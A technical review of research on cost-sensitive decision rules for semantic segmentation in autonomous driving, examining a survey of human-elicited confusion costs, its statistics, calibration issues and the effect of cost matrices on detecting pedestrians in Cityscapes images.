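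The drawback of averaging exponents is that it gives little weight to a minority who think a confusion is catastrophic. Suppose 60% of people rate confusion X at 1,000,000 and the rest at 1,000, while only 10% rate confusion Y at 1,000,000 and the rest at 1,000. Averaging the exponents makes X's cost about 32 times Y's, but averaging the values makes it only about six times Y's, because the 10% who chose 1,000,000 are enough to give Y a high average.

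A more basic worry is that people may have ignored the numbers. Someone who reads "fatal" and moves the slider to the end may not mean that a death is a million times worse than confusing a car with a bus. For participants like this, the survey was a seven-point rating scale, and the designers chose the cost assigned to each point. If each step had multiplied the cost by 3 instead of 10, the same slider positions from passengers would have produced a ratio of 3 between a missed human and a false one, instead of 10.

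The scale also had a maximum, and some people might have chosen a higher value if they could. The outsiders' average exponent was 5.51, which is possible only if at least half of their answers were at the highest position, since every other position is at least one step lower. Women averaged 5.65, so roughly two thirds or more of their answers were at the highest position.

### Do the groups really differ?

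Chan and colleagues tested this with a statistic called F, which compares the differences between two groups with the scatter of answers inside each group. For each of the 30 confusions, they squared the distance between each group's average and the overall average, and weighted it by the number of answers. They added up these values and divided the total by a measure of how far individual answers lay from their own group's average. A large F means the groups are further apart than expected from the scatter.

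To find out how large F gets by chance, they shuffled the group labels at random and recalculated F a million times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which F exceeded the value for the actual groups. It was 0.52% for passengers and outsiders, while for women and men no shuffle produced a larger F.

However, they apparently shuffled individual answers rather than participants, which treats ten answers from one person as if they came from ten people. They describe randomly assigning groups to "cost valuations", and the formulas in the appendix have an index for answers but none for participants.

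Shuffling individual answers makes the p-values too small. A participant who always chooses high costs contributes ten high answers to one group. Shuffling spreads these answers over both groups, where they largely cancel out, so the groups differ less in the shuffled data than they would from personal habits alone. Anyone with the raw data can fix this by shuffling participants instead, keeping each person's answers together.

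How much this matters depends on how similar one person's answers are. With about ten answers per person and a correlation of 0.1 between them, a p-value of 0.52% in a simple comparison of two averages would rise to about 4%. With a correlation of 0.3, it would rise to about 14%, and a p-value of one in a million would rise to only about 1%. The F-test compares whole matrices, so these figures are a rough guide, but they suggest that the gender difference is probably real and that the difference between perspectives is much less certain.

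The survey assigned perspectives at random, so any real difference between passengers and outsiders was caused by the instruction. The difference between women and men could also reflect what they studied or how they travelled.

Women gave higher costs than men for 27 of the 30 confusions, on average about twice as high. Part of this difference wouldn't affect a car, because doubling every cost changes none of its decisions, even though it shows up as a difference in the F-test. But scaling doesn't explain the whole gap, since women's cost for mistaking a human for drivable ground was 11 times men's.

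Chan and colleagues see people's costs as fairly homogeneous compared with the usual practice of treating all confusions as equally serious. They add up the differences cell by cell and get 4.02 between the perspectives and 3.64 between the genders, but 14.40 between all participants and equal costs. Their conclusion seems right but limited, since equal costs are easy to disagree with.

### What made the survey difficult

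At the end of the survey, participants could rate how complicated they had found it, from 1 (very simple) through 3 (challenging) to 5 (extremely complicated). The 412 who did so gave an average rating of 3.04. People who gave up halfway probably found it harder.

Many of the written comments were about the units. One participant suggested school grades or a scale from 1 to 10, and another couldn't tell which slider position would be right in relation to the other classes. Chan and colleagues reply that the scale suits the software, because in their earlier experiments a network's output changed gradually only when costs varied by powers of ten. They also wanted participants to see the actual costs, rather than give answers on an easier scale that would be converted later, and to find out whether the task requires technical knowledge. The comments suggest that it does, or at least that it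 requires practice. One person wrote that they only got a sense of what to rate higher or lower "in the course of the survey". With ten questions per person, much of the data may come from people who were still learning.

Participants also had trouble imagining what the car would do. One wrote, "I struggled to empathize with an AI". Another assumed that the car would swerve around any object, whatever its label, and so considered many confusions less serious. Someone with the same values who expected the car to drive straight on would have given different costs for the same pictures. Chan and colleagues suspect that some people were so busy understanding the task that they fell back on simple rules of thumb.

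The outsiders saw the same pictures as the passengers, taken from the car, with only a one-line instruction to imagine standing in the street. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this required an extra mental step. It may have weakened the effect of the perspective or added noise to the outsiders' answers.

Of the participants who gave their age, 55% were between 19 and 24 and about 93% were under 30. Two fifths of those who named a field were in the humanities, and 85% had a driving licence. The sample looks more like a university population than the general public. Chan and colleagues note that volunteers may be unusually interested in the topic and that the participants came from a limited region. Chan and colleagues neither recommend nor advise against using the resulting matrices.

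The most serious limitation is probably that participants couldn't see what their answers would do. Someone who wants a cautious car might set every slider high, but this has no effect because only the ratios between the costs matter. Chan and colleagues found that the groups that assigned higher costs to overlooking humans did not get the model that overlooked the fewest, which those participants are very unlikely to have intended.

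### Showing people the consequences

Chan and colleagues propose several improvements for a future survey. It could replace the sliders, show outsiders the scene from the pavement, and use finer classes so that participants could consider particularly vulnerable road users. Participants could also see a bird's-eye map of which pedestrians the software would detect or overlook using their costs, and then revise their answers. Researchers could also put participants in a driving simulator and observe how they react to moving traffic, instead of relying only on what they say about a still image. Chan and colleagues say that further research is needed to find out whether these changes would affect the results.

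Showing people outcomes would at least change some answers. *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025) had online participants rate the riskiness of real driving videos. The average rating was 4.01 when the video stopped 0.4 seconds before a small accident, and 4.61 after participants had seen the accident. The situation on the road was the same in both cases, so the increase could be due to hindsight as much as better information. The ratings also depended much more on how dangerous people thought an accident would be than on how likely they thought it was (standardised effects of 0.77 and 0.30).

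Confusion costs should reflect both how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. Mistaking a pedestrian for road is very harmful if it leads to a collision, but often it won't, because the pedestrian is on the other side of the street. A survey that illustrates each confusion with a crash would probably lead participants to assign higher costs to the confusions with the most dramatic videos. The bird's-eye map seems better because it shows what happens over hundreds of images. A simulator would be more vivid, but someone has to program what the simulated car does after a confusion, and the participants' costs would depend on that choice.

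### Comparing instead of pricing

People may find it easier to choose between two outcomes than to put a number on either. In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022), Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues tested this with ten people and a model that classifies breast tumours as malignant or benign. Participants saw two diagrams side by side, each showing how many of 100 patients a model had classified correctly and incorrectly, and clicked on the one they preferred.

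With two classes, such as cancer and no cancer, the only ratio to find is how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm. Let a false alarm cost a and a missed cancer 1 − a. If a patient has cancer with probability p, the expected cost of not raising the alarm is p(1 − a), and the expected cost of raising it is (1 − p)a. Raising the alarm has the lower expected cost when p is greater than a. So the probability threshold someone prefers for raising the alarm equals their a, which gives their cost ratio, (1 − a)/a.

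The software finds this threshold by repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 1. In each round, it asks for four comparisons between models with evenly spaced thresholds and keeps the half indicated by the answers. After five rounds, or 20 comparisons, the range is about 0.03 wide.

The resulting ratios ranged from 1.8 to 31, with six of the ten people at 6 or 7. Ali and colleagues then showed each participant 15 more random pairs and checked how often the elicited ratio predicted their choice. It did so 73% of the time for one person and 87% to 100% of the time for the others. The study had no baseline to compare these rates with, and many random pairs may be so lopsided that almost any ratio would predict the answer.

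The interviews afterwards are more informative for street scenes. All the participants knew which mistake was worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. The Wuppertal survey asked people to make that judgment 50 times. The participants agreed that comparing mistakes was easier, but they also wanted a description of what each mistake would mean for a patient, financially and emotionally. People who compare mistakes therefore still need the consequences explained to them.

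The method would need work before anyone could use it for traffic. The survey's six groups have 30 costs and therefore 29 ratios, which would take 580 comparisons at 20 per ratio. The 342 costs for all 19 classes would take more than 6,800. Researchers could divide the comparisons among many people, but then no single person would supply a complete matrix. Theoretical work has extended the method to more than two classes, but Ali and colleagues knew of no earlier test with people, even with two classes.

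The search also measures large ratios imprecisely. The lowest threshold in the study, 0.031, corresponds to a ratio of 31, but the search only narrows the threshold to a range 0.03 wide, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 20 to 63. A ratio of 10,000 would correspond to a threshold of 0.0001, which is far too small for this search to find. A version for traffic would have to repeatedly halve the range of exponents instead of the range of thresholds.

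### Experts, laws, fines and brakes

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends usually defining costs together with experts in the task. Traffic-safety experts would have less trouble with the units and would know more about which confusions lead to crashes, but they have no special authority on how many unnecessary emergency stops are as bad as one injured pedestrian.

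Traffic law is another possible source of costs, and perhaps a more neutral one, since it already distinguishes between kinds of road user and kinds of road. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) arranges classes in a tree based partly on legal categories, and finds that distances in the tree reflect severity only to a limited degree. Most confusions between legal categories lead directly to a broken rule, so the paper treats them as critical. It finds only four confusions that might err on the safe side, and rejects two of them because confusing a motorway or a built-up area with something else means driving at the wrong speed. A cost matrix made this way would come close to giving every confusion the same cost, which severity weighting is meant to avoid.

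*Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) builds a cost matrix for traffic signs from the estimated cost of the violations that a confusion could cause, including fines and damage to the vehicle. The costs are therefore in money, which everyone understands, and people can check the figures. But legislators set fines for many reasons, including deterrence, and repair bills don't measure harm to pedestrians. Injury records would measure harm more directly, but they would have to be linked to specific confusions, which accident reports on human drivers don't contain.

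Another approach is to calculate how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of an error, rather than rely on opinions or prices. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this for object detectors on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. It found that 70% to 84% of the missed objects posed no danger when judged by braking, and that 98% to 99% of all errors were safe when judged by steering. The calculation still overstates the danger because it ignores lanes. About 90% of the missed cars that it rated as critical for braking were not in the vehicle's path.

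These calculations use positions and speeds, which the Wuppertal participants had to guess from a still image. They can show that one missed pedestrian requires emergency braking while another requires no response. They don't determine how many unnecessary stops are as bad as one missed pedestrian, so someone would still have to decide that before combining the two kinds of error into a single score.

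## How do costs change the class a model reports?

A cost matrix can help choose the labels as well as score a finished label map. The model and its probabilities for every pixel stay the same, but a different, cost-based decision rule turns those probabilities into classes. This rule may label a pixel with 55% for road and 40% for person as a person, depending on how much worse it is to miss a person than to detect one who isn't there.

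### Cost times probability

For a single pixel, the cost-based rule has four steps:

1. Take a candidate class k.
2. For every class y that the pixel might really belong to, multiply the cost C(k, y) by the model's probability for y.
3. Add up the products. The sum is the expected cost of reporting k.
4. Do this for every candidate and report the class with the lowest sum.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a small box in a street image that contains either street or a dog. The model assigns a probability of 60% to street and 40% to dog. Reporting street when the box contains a dog has a cost of 2, and reporting a dog when it contains street has a cost of 1.

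| Reported class | Cost if it is really street (60%) | Cost if it is really a dog (40%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 0 | 2 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |

The rule reports a dog, even though the model considers street more likely.

If the probabilities are right, no other rule has a lower expected cost per pixel under the same cost matrix. An image's total cost is the sum of its pixels' costs, so choosing the class with the lowest expected cost at each pixel also gives the label map with the lowest expected total.

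### The default is a cost matrix too

If every confusion costs 1, the expected cost of reporting class k is 1 − p(k), the combined probability of all the other classes. This is lowest for the most probable class, so the cost-based rule picks that class. In the dog example, the expected cost would be 0.4 for street and 0.6 for dog, and the answer would be street again.

The most-probable-class rule, which the papers also call the MAP or Bayes rule, treats all confusions as equally costly, so it suits someone with the "robotistic" attitude. A developer who uses it without thinking about costs is still using a matrix of equal costs. Chan and colleagues conclude that "choices about these numbers have already been made", and that the remaining question is whether anyone makes them deliberately.

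Here too, only the ratios between the costs matter, because multiplying every cost by the same factor multiplies every candidate's sum by that factor. With costs of 200 and 100, the sums in the dog example would be 80 and 60, and the model would still report a dog.

### A threshold for two classes

When a pixel can only be road or person, the rule reduces to a threshold, as in the tumour study. Reporting person is cheaper when p(person) × C(road, person) exceeds p(road) × C(person, road). Since p(road) = 1 − p(person), this means

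p(person) > C(person, road) / (C(person, road) + C(road, person))

The probability threshold for reporting a class is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this formula to Elkan and notes that equal costs give a threshold of 50%. In an example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods for assessing and correcting predicted probabilities, false alarms are four times as costly as misses, and the threshold rises to 80%.

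For street scenes, the threshold falls as missing a person becomes relatively more costly:

| Cost of a missed person relative to a false one | Report person above |
|---|---|
| 1 (equal costs) | 50% |
| 10 (passengers in the Wuppertal survey) | 9% |
| 30 (outsiders in the survey) | 3% |
| 1,000 (altruistic matrix of 2019) | 0.1% |

Lowering the threshold for a class relabels only the pixels whose probability for that class falls between the new threshold and the old one. A network that assigns nearly every pixel a probability of 99.9% for one class has few such pixels, so even a large change in costs may alter only the outlines of objects. The same change relabels many more pixels if the network's probabilities are less extreme.

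### Three matrices, one network

In 2019, Chan and colleagues applied their hand-written altruistic and egoistic matrices to DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network. Under the default rule, its mean IoU on the Cityscapes validation images was 79.55%. They set costs between six groups of classes and expanded these to all 19 classes. Confusions within a group had a cost of 0.1, so that the network still chose the most probable class in the group. They also set the cost of reporting sky to 1,000, which prevented the network from choosing it.

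Precision and recall were measured in two regions of the image. The street region contains the positions where road is the most frequent class in the dataset, and the sidewalk region contains those where sidewalk is the most frequent.

| Class and region | | Altruistic | Default | Egoistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, street | Recall | 99.81% | 94.98% | 70.07% |
| | Precision | 41.12% | 89.87% | 93.88% |
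| Person, sidewalk | Recall | 99.86% | 93.93% | 54.81% |
| | Precision | 39.42% | 88.36% | 95.07% |
| Building, street | Recall | 93.65% | 94.94% | 99.93% |
| | Precision | 22.56% | 80.99% | 15.15% |
| Building, sidewalk | Recall | 95.22% | 94.58% | 99.90% |
| | Precision | 24.94% | 87.76% | 18.48% |

For every 1,000 pixels of real people in the street region, the default rule misses about 50 and falsely reports 107 other pixels as person. The altruistic matrix misses only 2 but falsely reports about 1,430, which is 27 extra false pixels for each person pixel it recovers. If these were the only errors that mattered, the altruistic matrix would be better than the default for anyone who considers a missed pixel more than 27 times as bad as a false one.

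With the egoistic matrix, the model misses about 299 person pixels and falsely reports 46. Using this matrix avoids 61 false reports but adds 249 misses, which is worthwhile only if a false report is at least four times as bad as a miss.

The pixels the default rule misses are mostly parts of people standing behind cars or around corners. The altruistic matrix therefore often completes the outline of someone the network had already partly found. Chan and colleagues also mapped the people the network missed completely, and found almost none with the altruistic matrix.

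### Why the egoistic matrix loses people

The egoistic matrix favours buildings over people. Reporting a person where there is a building costs 1,000, while reporting a building where there is a person costs 1, so between these two classes the rule reports a person only when the probability of a person is above 99.9%. The matrix does not favour road over people, because mistaking either for the other costs 10, which leaves the threshold at the default 50%.

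Take a pixel with 55% for road, 40% for person and 5% for building. The three matrices give the following expected costs:

| Reported class | Equal costs | Altruistic | Egoistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road (55%) | **0.45** | 400.5 | 54.0 |
| Person (40%) | 0.60 | **0.6** | 55.5 |
| Building (5%) | 0.95 | 40.6 | **5.9** |

The model reports a different class under each cost matrix. Under the egoistic matrix, it reports the least likely class, because a 5% chance of hitting a building outweighs every other risk.

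With more than two classes, the rule can even report a class to which the model assigns zero probability. If the model gives a pixel a 50% chance of being a person and a 50% chance of being a car, the expected cost under the egoistic matrix is 50 for either answer but only 5.5 for building. The rule therefore reports building, because the matrix assigns low costs to mistaking a person or a car for a building. A network is likely to assign similar probabilities to person and car where cars partly hide people, so this effect probably contributes to the low recall for people and the 15% precision for buildings.

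Even a thoroughly selfish passenger probably wouldn't want such an answer. The experiment shows that costs can change a label map drastically, but part of the effect comes from how individual cells in the matrix interact, which is hard to foresee when filling it in one pair at a time. Before using a matrix, a developer could test it on a few made-up probability distributions to see whether the answers make sense.

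### Costs from class frequency

Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues, in *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*, present the maximum-likelihood rule as a way out of having to choose costs. It makes missing a class more costly the rarer that class is:

C(k, y) = 1 / f(y)

Here f(y) is the share of training pixels that belong to the true class y. The expected cost of reporting k is the sum of p(y) / f(y) over all classes except k, which equals the sum over all classes minus p(k) / f(k). The sum over all classes is the same for every k, so the rule reports the class with the highest p(k) / f(k).

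By Bayes' theorem, dividing the model's probability for each class by that class's frequency removes the effect of how common the class is (the prior). The result measures how typical the pixel's appearance is of each class, which statisticians call the likelihood. Choosing the class with the highest likelihood would be the right decision if all classes were equally common and all confusions had equal costs.

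*Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019), the group's first paper on this rule, prints the cost formula with the frequency of the predicted class instead of the true class. The formula as printed would give a rule that favours common classes. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues used the correct rule, and their later papers correct the formula.

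DS20k is a private Volkswagen dataset of 20,000 images that includes motorways and country roads, where people are rare. On 200 test images, replacing the default rule with the maximum-likelihood rule raised average recall for patches of person pixels from 48.1% to 73.1% and cut the share of people the network missed completely from 36% to 17%. But precision fell from 61.1% to 37.4%. The images contained 368 patches of person pixels, while the default rule predicted 289 and the maximum-likelihood rule predicted 857.

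Some of the false alarms arose because Chan and colleagues calculated the frequencies separately for each position in the image. People hardly ever appear near the top, so even a tiny probability of a person there can produce the highest score when divided by a still smaller frequency. The researchers had to smooth the frequencies and set a minimum of 0.00001 to avoid dividing by zero. But position-specific frequencies can also help find people in unusual places. In an image cropped to put a person where the network would normally predict a sign, using them identified nearly all of the person, whereas using a single frequency for the whole image produced the label "sign".

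Class frequency is a poor substitute for severity, although the rule based on it needs no survey or opinions. DS20k has about 115 times as many pixels of drivable ground as of people, while the corresponding ratio for road in Cityscapes is about 25. Using these overall ratios, the rule would label a pixel with 97% for road and 3% for person as person with the DS20k frequencies, which put the threshold for person at 0.9%, and as road with the Cityscapes ones, which put it at 3.8%. Relative to a false alarm, a missed pedestrian would count more than four times as much with DS20k as with Cityscapes, because the Volkswagen drivers who recorded DS20k also drove in the countryside.

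Rare classes also aren't necessarily important. In Cityscapes, walls, fences and poles are about as rare as pedestrians, so the rule would assign about the same cost to missing a fence as to missing a person. For their next experiment, the researchers merged the classes into eight broad categories, so that people became rare compared with every other category. This is a sensible fix, but adjusting the classes until the costs look right is itself a judgment about severity.

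### Filtering out the false alarms

Lowering the threshold for people recovers some who would otherwise be missed, but it also produces many false detections. *MetaFusion* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) uses a second classifier to try to keep the recovered people and discard the false detections.

Their method first makes two label maps from the same probabilities, one with the default rule and one with the maximum-likelihood rule. Chan notes in his dissertation, *Detecting Anything Overlooked in Semantic Segmentation* (2022), that the second map takes almost no extra computation. Every patch of people in the default map lies inside a patch of people in the maximum-likelihood map, because when the most probable class is also the rarest, dividing by class frequency extends its lead. Patches of people in the maximum-likelihood map that touch no person in the default map are the doubtful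 cases.

The second classifier, a set of decision trees, classifies each doubtful patch using 56 measurements. These include the network's uncertainty inside the patch and along its edge, the patch's position in the image, and the classes surrounding it. The most informative measurement was whether the patch borders a bicycle, since a possible person next to a bicycle is more likely to be real. If the classifier accepts the patch, it is labeled as a person in the final map. Otherwise it keeps the default label.

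Chan and colleagues tested this with a small and a large version of DeepLabv3+ on the Cityscapes validation images. They also tried weaker versions of the maximum-likelihood rule, which blend the class frequencies with a constant. The "mild" and "strong" rows below are two of these, with 90% and 99% of the full frequency weighting. The counts are numbers of patches of the combined class "human", and a patch is considered found if even one pixel overlaps.

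| Network and rule | Mean IoU | False humans | Missed humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, default | 68.4% | 865 | 839 |
| Small, mild weighting | 67.5% | 1,644 | 631 |
| Small, strong weighting | 65.3% | 2,827 | 496 |
| Small, maximum likelihood | 60.0% | 4,885 | 476 |
| Small, maximum likelihood with filter | 68.0% | 1,606 | 553 |
| Large, default | 75.3% | 774 | 679 |
| Large, mild weighting | 74.6% | 1,314 | 530 |
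| Large, strong weighting | 73.2% | 2,068 | 433 |
| Large, maximum likelihood | 70.5% | 3,003 | 421 |
| Large, maximum likelihood with filter | 75.0% | 1,272 | 508 |

With the small network, the unfiltered maximum-likelihood rule produces 11 additional false humans for each real one it recovers. The filter reduces this to 2.6 and preserves nearly all of the mean IoU. This comparison somewhat overstates the filter's benefit, because the full rule is a weak baseline. Going from strong weighting to the full rule recovers only 20 more people and adds 2,058 false alarms.

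Mild weighting is a fairer comparison because it produces about as many false alarms as the filtered rule. The filtered rule misses 78 fewer people than mild weighting with the small network, but only 22 fewer with the large one. Chan and colleagues explain that the large network is more confident, so the two maps differ in fewer places and the second classifier has less to learn from. If that is the reason, the filter may add even less to today's stronger networks, though nobody seems to have tested this.

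Whether the filter is worth using also depends on the costs. If a missed human is 10 times as bad as a false one, roughly the passengers' ratio in the survey, the filtered rule has the lowest total cost in the table for both networks. At 30 times, close to the outsiders' ratio, strong weighting without the filter has a lower total cost for both. The filter removes thousands of false humans, but it also removes 77 real ones with the small network and 87 with the large one, and at a high enough ratio the harm from missing them outweighs the benefit of removing the false ones. Chan and colleagues trained the second classifier only to tell real patches from false ones. For a higher ratio, it could also use a cost-based threshold, so that it keeps patches that are probably false but might be real.

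### When the probabilities are wrong

All these calculations assume that the model's percentages are accurate. A model is calibrated if its percentages match how often it is right, so about one in ten of the pixels it gives a 10% chance of being a person should show a person. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) states that the cost-based rule is optimal on average for calibrated probabilities, which allows developers to add costs after training instead of during it. The rule isn't guaranteed to be optimal if the probabilities are uncalibrated. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds can't guarantee error rates when a model is poorly calibrated or overconfident.

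An overconfident network can lead the rule to report the class with the higher expected cost, even when the cost matrix is correct. Suppose the network gives 97% for road and 3% for person to a group of pixels of which 15% really are people. If mistaking a person for road costs 10 and the reverse costs 1, the rule reports person only when its probability is above about 9%, so it reports road. At the true frequency of 15%, reporting road has an expected cost of 1.5, while reporting person has an expected cost of 0.85.

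A common correction is temperature scaling. Before a network outputs probabilities, it calculates a raw score for each class. Temperature scaling divides these scores by one number, the temperature, which developers choose using labelled images that the network hasn't trained on. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. In the example, a temperature of 2 raises the probability of person from 3% to 15%, so the rule now reports a person.

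Temperature scaling preserves the order of the class probabilities, so it never changes a label map made with the most-probable-class rule. Developers who use only that rule can therefore ignore calibration without affecting their mean IoU. If they later add costs, the reported class also depends on the sizes of the probabilities, so poor calibration can change the label map.

*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026) measured how far off predicted probabilities are on Cityscapes. Its main measure is the expected calibration error. *DA-Cal* (2026) defines this by grouping predictions into bins by confidence, then averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. A single network had an error of 0.063, about six percentage points. A variant of the measure that accounts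 for distance from object boundaries gave 0.182.

Averaging the raw scores of five networks improved segmentation but barely helped calibration, leaving a calibration error of 0.058. Temperature scaling, fitted on just 50 images, reduced this error to 0.012. Calibration error near object edges fell from 0.170 to 0.079, so the probabilities remained much less reliable there. This matters for distant people, who take up few pixels, most of them near an edge.

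These results are encouraging, but they don't quite measure what a cost-based rule needs. The expected calibration error concerns only the confidence in the most probable class, whereas the decision about a possible pedestrian may depend on whether a network that gives "person" a probability of 3% should have given it 15%. It also averages over all pixels, few of which show people. The negative log-likelihood is more relevant because it penalizes a network for giving the true class a low probability, even when another class is more probable. Temperature scaling lowered it from 0.434 to 0.338, but common classes dominate this average too. A direct check would take all pixels where the network gives "person" a probability between 1% and 10% and count how many show people.

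Another option is to find the threshold by trial instead of using a formula. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* describes a method that tries many thresholds on labelled data and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. This works even if the probabilities are distorted, as long as more likely cases still get higher numbers. The search is simple with two classes, but with 19 there is no single threshold to find.

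Both corrections depend on labelled images that resemble what the car will encounter. *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier findings that calibration gets significantly worse when conditions change, and describes this as a serious risk for autonomous driving. A temperature that suits Cityscapes' fair-weather images could leave a network overconfident on a wet night, and the 9% threshold would then miss more people than intended when the costs were set.

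## What happened when the survey's costs were applied?

Chan and colleagues tested the survey's average cost matrices on the 500 Cityscapes validation images. In a DeepLabV3+ network that Nvidia had trained, they replaced the most-probable-class rule with the cost-based one. All figures are percentages.

| Costs from | Mean IoU | Mean recall | Mean precision | Human recall | Human precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
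| Default (equal costs) | 90.0 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 | 88.2 |
| All participants | 81.6 | 94.4 | 85.3 | 94.3 | 85.5 |
| Passengers | 82.3 | 94.7 | 85.9 | 94.6 | 85.0 |
| Men | 82.0 | 94.6 | 85.8 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| Women | 80.9 | 94.1 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 86.0 |
| Outsiders | 81.1 | 93.9 | 85.1 | 93.7 | 86.2 |

Applying any of the survey's cost matrices identifies more of the human pixels than the default rule does, but also wrongly labels more pixels as human. In Chan and colleagues' example image, the label maps look very similar, though the patches labelled human are slightly larger under the survey's costs.

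By default, the network labelled 14.9 million pixels as human, of which about 1.76 million were wrong. With the passengers' costs, it labelled 15.9 million, of which about 2.38 million were wrong. The passengers' matrix therefore recovered roughly 395,000 human pixels and added 624,000 false ones, or 1.6 false pixels for each one recovered. The hand-written altruistic matrix of 2019 added about 27 false pixels for each one recovered, though with another network and only in the street region.

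The number of pixels wrongly labeled as human rose by 36%, and these are the errors that would make a car brake for pedestrians who aren't there. The paper's discussion of industrial use describes the false positive rate as almost unchanged, which is true as a share of all non-human pixels. That share rose from about 0.17% to 0.23%.

### Why did mean IoU fall by eight points?

Better detection of people explains very little of the drop from 90.0 to 81.6, because the reported IoU of the human class fell only slightly, from 84.1% to 82.7%, with the matrix of all participants.

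Even those two numbers look doubtful. IoU can be calculated from precision and recall (1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1), which gives 81.8% for the default and 81.3% for all participants. For passengers, the formula gives a human IoU of 81.1%, within half a point of the other groups, but the printed figure is 79.9%, which makes their matrix look clearly the worst for people.

The sky is a more likely cause. The survey left it out, so under the survey's costs the network gives every sky pixel some other label. If the averages exclude the sky class but still count its pixels, each of these pixels is a false positive for the class it is assigned to, while no class in the averages loses a correct pixel. This would lower mean precision and barely change mean recall, as in the table. The averages do seem to exclude sky, since a sky recall of zero would alone have lowered mean recall by about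 five points, even spread over 19 classes.

Road and sidewalk may account for some of the rest. Between these two classes, the rule chooses road only when its probability exceeds 62% under the passengers' costs, or 84% under the outsiders' costs. Road is such a large class that losing a few pixels barely affects its recall, but the same pixels can noticeably lower the precision of the smaller sidewalk class. Scores for each class would show which explanation matters more, but Chan and colleagues give separate scores only for humans.

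In either case, the eight points are a poor estimate of how far mean IoU must fall to find more people. In the group's earlier experiment with class frequencies, mild weighting cut the number of humans the larger network missed by about a fifth and lowered mean IoU by only 0.7 points.

### Counting overlooked people

Because nearby people dominate pixel recall, Chan and colleagues also counted individuals. The correct labels outline each person separately, so they could check what share of the pixels in each outline the network had labelled as human. They counted a person as detected if that share exceeded 50%, and as overlooked otherwise.

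With this criterion, a distant pedestrian of 400 pixels goes from overlooked to detected when the number of correctly labelled pixels rises from 190 to 210. The criterion also ignores pixels wrongly labelled human around the pedestrian's outline, which helps matrices that enlarge the human patches.

The counting software originally used a stricter test, described in *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving* (Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues, 2021). The test measured each person's IoU, which falls when the predicted patch spills into the background, but it was adjusted so that a patch covering two people standing together isn't penalised for the second person. Using that measure with the survey's matrices would show how many of the extra detections are just larger patches.

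Chan and colleagues counted the overlooked people within two assumed braking distances, 46.5 metres for a car travelling at up to 50 km/h and 20.6 metres for one at up to 30 km/h.

| Overlooked people | Default | Outsiders | Women | Men | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h zone (46.5 m) | 745 | 607 | 599 | 550 | 534 |
| 30 km/h zone (20.6 m) | 90 | 82 | 81 | 79 | 77 |

Applying the passengers' costs reduces the number of overlooked people by 211 (28%) in the larger zone and by 13 (14%) in the smaller one. Nearly all of the improvement is therefore among people more than 20.6 metres away.

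The distances are long. A rule of thumb in the German Road Safety Council's guide, *Praxishilfen zur Verkehrssicherheit Abstand*, gives a braking distance of 12.5 metres at 50 km/h in good conditions, plus 15 metres covered while the driver reacts. The total of 27.5 metres is well short of 46.5 metres. Brüggemann and colleagues used zones of 12.5, 25 and 50 metres and called their model of the reachable area a placeholder without a basis in research.

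A long distance is the cautious choice because roads can be wet, but it means counting many people whom the car could easily avoid. The zone also covers the camera's whole 60-degree field of view, which is 46.5 metres wide at the far edge. Most streets are much narrower, so the count includes people on the pavement as well as those in the car's way.

### The percentages don't match the total

In the published table, the 50 km/h zone contains 2,394 people. The table lists 534 of them (13.5%) as overlooked with the passengers' costs and 745 (18.9%) with the default rule. But 534 is 22.3% of 2,394, and 745 is 31.1%. The percentages for the 30 km/h zone are correct.

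The printed 13.5% fits a total of 3,942, and the other four percentages for the 50 km/h zone imply nearly the same number. This is close to the number of people in the entire validation set, which *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017), a set of extra annotations for Cityscapes, puts at 3,938. The June 2022 preprint and the journal version have the same figures, so the error was not corrected in peer review.

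The simplest explanation is that someone divided the number of overlooked people in the zone by the number of people at all distances, rather than the number in the zone. In that case the counts are right and the percentages are too low. The default rule would then overlook 655 of the 1,577 people between 20.6 and 46.5 metres, or 42%, compared with 11% of those closer to the car. The increase is steep, but distant people are harder to detect because they are small and often partly hidden.

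Alternatively, the percentages may be right and the 745 and 534 may count overlooked people at all distances, in which case the row's label "within braking distance" is wrong. The total could also be a copying mistake, since 2,394 and 3,942 contain the same digits in a different order.

The comparison between the matrices holds under each of these explanations because all five counts refer to the same people. With the passengers' costs, the network overlooks 28% fewer people than with the default. It is still unclear whether the network overlooks about one person in seven with those costs or more than one in five, and how many of the 211 additional people were close enough to matter.

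### Higher stated costs, more overlooked people

Outsiders assigned much higher costs than passengers to mistaking a human for drivable ground, and women assigned much higher costs than men. Yet in the 50 km/h zone, using the outsiders' cost matrix resulted in 73 more overlooked people than using the passengers', and using the women's resulted in 49 more than using the men's. The differences were in the same direction in the 30 km/h zone, but were only five and two people, respectively.

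Chan and colleagues explain this by noting that only relative costs matter. Outsiders and women also generally assigned higher costs to reporting a human who isn't there, so part of the effect cancels out.

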